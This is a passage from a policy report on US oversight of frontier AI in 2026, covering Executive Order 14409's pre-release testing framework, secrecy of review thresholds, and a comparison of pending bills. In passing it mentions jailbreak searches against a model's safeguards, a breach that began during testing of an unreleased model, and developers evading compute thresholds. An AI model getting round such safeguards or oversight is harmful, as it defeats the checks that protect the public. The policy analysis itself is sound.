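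The cases also show that a company needs much less evidence to withhold its own product than a government needs to withdraw someone else's. OpenAI can act on a suspicion without justifying its decision to anyone, but a government may have to defend its decision in court. By 23 June, a legal technology company had already sued over the Fable order. Yet officials published no test results to support either of the restrictions they sought.

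### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The order directs a group led by the National Security Agency (NSA) to design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release. Developers and officials can also agree on "trusted partners" who get early access. According to the Cato Institute, the order's text means it cannot be read as a licensing scheme, and De Mooy points out that a president cannot create one unless Congress passes a law.

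Developers nevertheless have a strong reason to take part. Kessler told the House committee that his bureau could restrict the spread of a company's models if it ignored the order's procedure, and that developers now knew this. The Cato Institute calls the arrangement licensing in disguise and predicts that companies that refuse the tests will face retaliation.

The Fable case supports the first half of that criticism better than the second. Anthropic had not refused to cooperate. It says it worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the safeguards. Its two models still went offline. Passing a voluntary review may therefore not protect another developer if officials later see something that worries them.

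Thirty days is slightly longer than the 20 business days in the European Union's code of practice. In that time, testers could run automated tests, work on elicitation and search for jailbreaks, but they could not run an eight-week laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues. A decision about biological weapons would therefore rest on surrogates such as written plans, or on human trials of an earlier version of the model.

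### What the government keeps secret

The White House says it will not publish the framework, and there are sound reasons for keeping parts of it secret. The usual reasons for hiding test questions from attackers and developers apply, and a detailed hacking test could also reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about. Publishing a threshold can also help developers evade it. Earlier US proposals covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and De Mooy notes that developers can keep a training run just under such a threshold, then improve the model with methods that need little computing.

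These reasons apply mainly to the tasks and methods. In export controls on other technology, the government has for decades published the limits that trigger a control, such as the length of an encryption key or the speed of a processor, while classifying its methods of assessment. De Mooy wants officials to do the same for AI. They would publish the kinds of ability that bring a model under review and the standard of evidence they apply, but keep their test questions secret. A developer could then predict, before it finished training a model, whether the model would be covered.

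Secrecy especially weakens two of the five requirements, that the threshold and the analysis plan be set before testing. Officials who keep both secret may well have set them in advance, but nobody else can confirm that they did not change them after seeing the result. An official who dislikes a company could change the threshold, and an honest official would have no way to prove that it had not been changed.

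The government could show that it set the threshold before a review without revealing what the threshold was. Before each review, it could publish a hash of the classified plan, the same kind of short code that could identify a model's weights. A judge or congressional committee with security clearance could later check that the plan on file matched the hash. This check would not show that the threshold was sensible.

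De Mooy also proposes limiting the length of each review and requiring it to end in one of five results: release, release with conditions, limited release, a short delay for more evidence, or a restriction under a named law. The developer would get written reasons and could appeal to another authority. Each year the government would publish how many models it had reviewed, how long the reviews took, and what it decided. Researchers could use those figures to compare the decisions with later incidents, which is how a regulator would learn whether its tests worked.

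### The bills before Congress

By December 2026 Congress had several proposals to replace this arrangement with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The proposals differ in who does the testing and who has to prove what.

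Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would introduce licensing and bar the sale of any advanced model without approval. Independent organisations, rather than the government, would verify that developers met the requirements. This is approval regulation in Carpenter and Ezell's full sense, and it puts the burden of proof on the developer.

Three members of the House outlined the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The act would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before anyone used them, even within the company. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which would require a measure of capability that reaches its ceiling more slowly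 than current ones do.

The FRONTIER Act requires the least of developers before release. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). In the original version, licensed independent organisations would assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that the new text was still unpublished a week after she released a summary of it. Hashim and colleagues say the revision has no binding federal safety standards.

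Anthropic's draft bill would make blocking a model much harder. Baker Botts explains that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a risk above the draft's limits on deaths or damage. Outside evaluators would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours.

| Proposal | Who tests or assesses | What stops a model | Which of the five requirements it comes closest to |
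|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Lack of approval | Repeatable results, through outside verification |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | Failing government standards, or unacceptable danger | A threshold set beforehand, once the regulator writes one |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed independent organisations | "Imminent catastrophic risk" (July version) | Repeatable results, through outside assessment |
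| Anthropic's draft | Registered outside evaluators | A judge's order | A threshold set beforehand, for the size of the harm but not its probability |

Outside assessment only partly meets the requirement for repeatable results, because an assessor may check a developer's work without running an independent test. Hashim and colleagues mention no rule on validated endpoints, positive controls or analysis plans fixed before testing in any of the three congressional bills. These requirements are the hardest for existing evaluations to meet, and they determine how much confidence a clean result justifies.

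A law does not need to contain such detail. The drug statute requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations" and leaves FDA to explain what that means, but the phrase still gives the agency a standard to enforce and courts a standard to hold the agency to. The terms "unacceptably dangerous" and "imminent catastrophic risk" describe the danger that justifies a refusal but do not specify what kind of evidence can establish that danger. A bill could specify this in one sentence, by requiring a developer who claims that a model lacks an ability to show that its tests would have detected that ability.

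The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency halting orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues call this delay the bill's biggest problem because AI advances so quickly. The delay could also recreate the conditions of June 2026 for a year and a half, because the secretary could stop a model before the regulator had written the standards for doing so. Requiring emergency orders to expire after a few weeks unless the government publishes its evidence would limit that danger.

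The American AI Security Act takes the opposite risk by giving the government 30 days to review a model and permitting release if it misses the deadline. This default would protect developers from endless delay, and De Mooy favours one too. But an unfinished test provides no evidence. A model with a 10% chance of being dangerous before the review would still have a 10% chance when the deadline passed. An understaffed regulator would approve models by falling behind, and a developer would gain by being slow to answer questions. De Mooy's version is safer because the government could still restrict the model after the deadline if it named its legal authority and its reasons.

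Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested a longer wait in an outline published on 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. An eight-week trial with people would fit within that period, but not within a 30-day review. Amodei proposed the wait for AI development, not public release, but a regulator could use the same period to collect evidence that takes longer to gather.

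The AI Kill Switch Act, a narrower bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would exclude some of the most useful evidence. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. According to Broadband Breakfast, the incident must occur outside structured testing, and the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The Hugging Face breach began during a test of an unreleased model, so it might not have counted, even though incidents during training and testing gave the clearest warnings that summer.

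The June order is a fair test of all these proposals. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would probably have lost, because at least eight other models could repeat the demonstration the judge would have seen. The word "catastrophic" in the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have raised the same difficulty. Under the MONITOR Act, the argument over Fable 5's safeguards would have taken place before 9 June, so a delay would not have disrupted anyone's work. But the Amazon researchers might still have found their technique after approval, so the regulator would also have needed a rule for how serious a new jailbreak must be to reopen the case.

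Whether any of this will become law is uncertain. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models and sees some support in both parties, but a Republican president would have to sign the bill. Until a law passes, the voluntary framework remains in place, and the export control bureau can still send a developer another letter.
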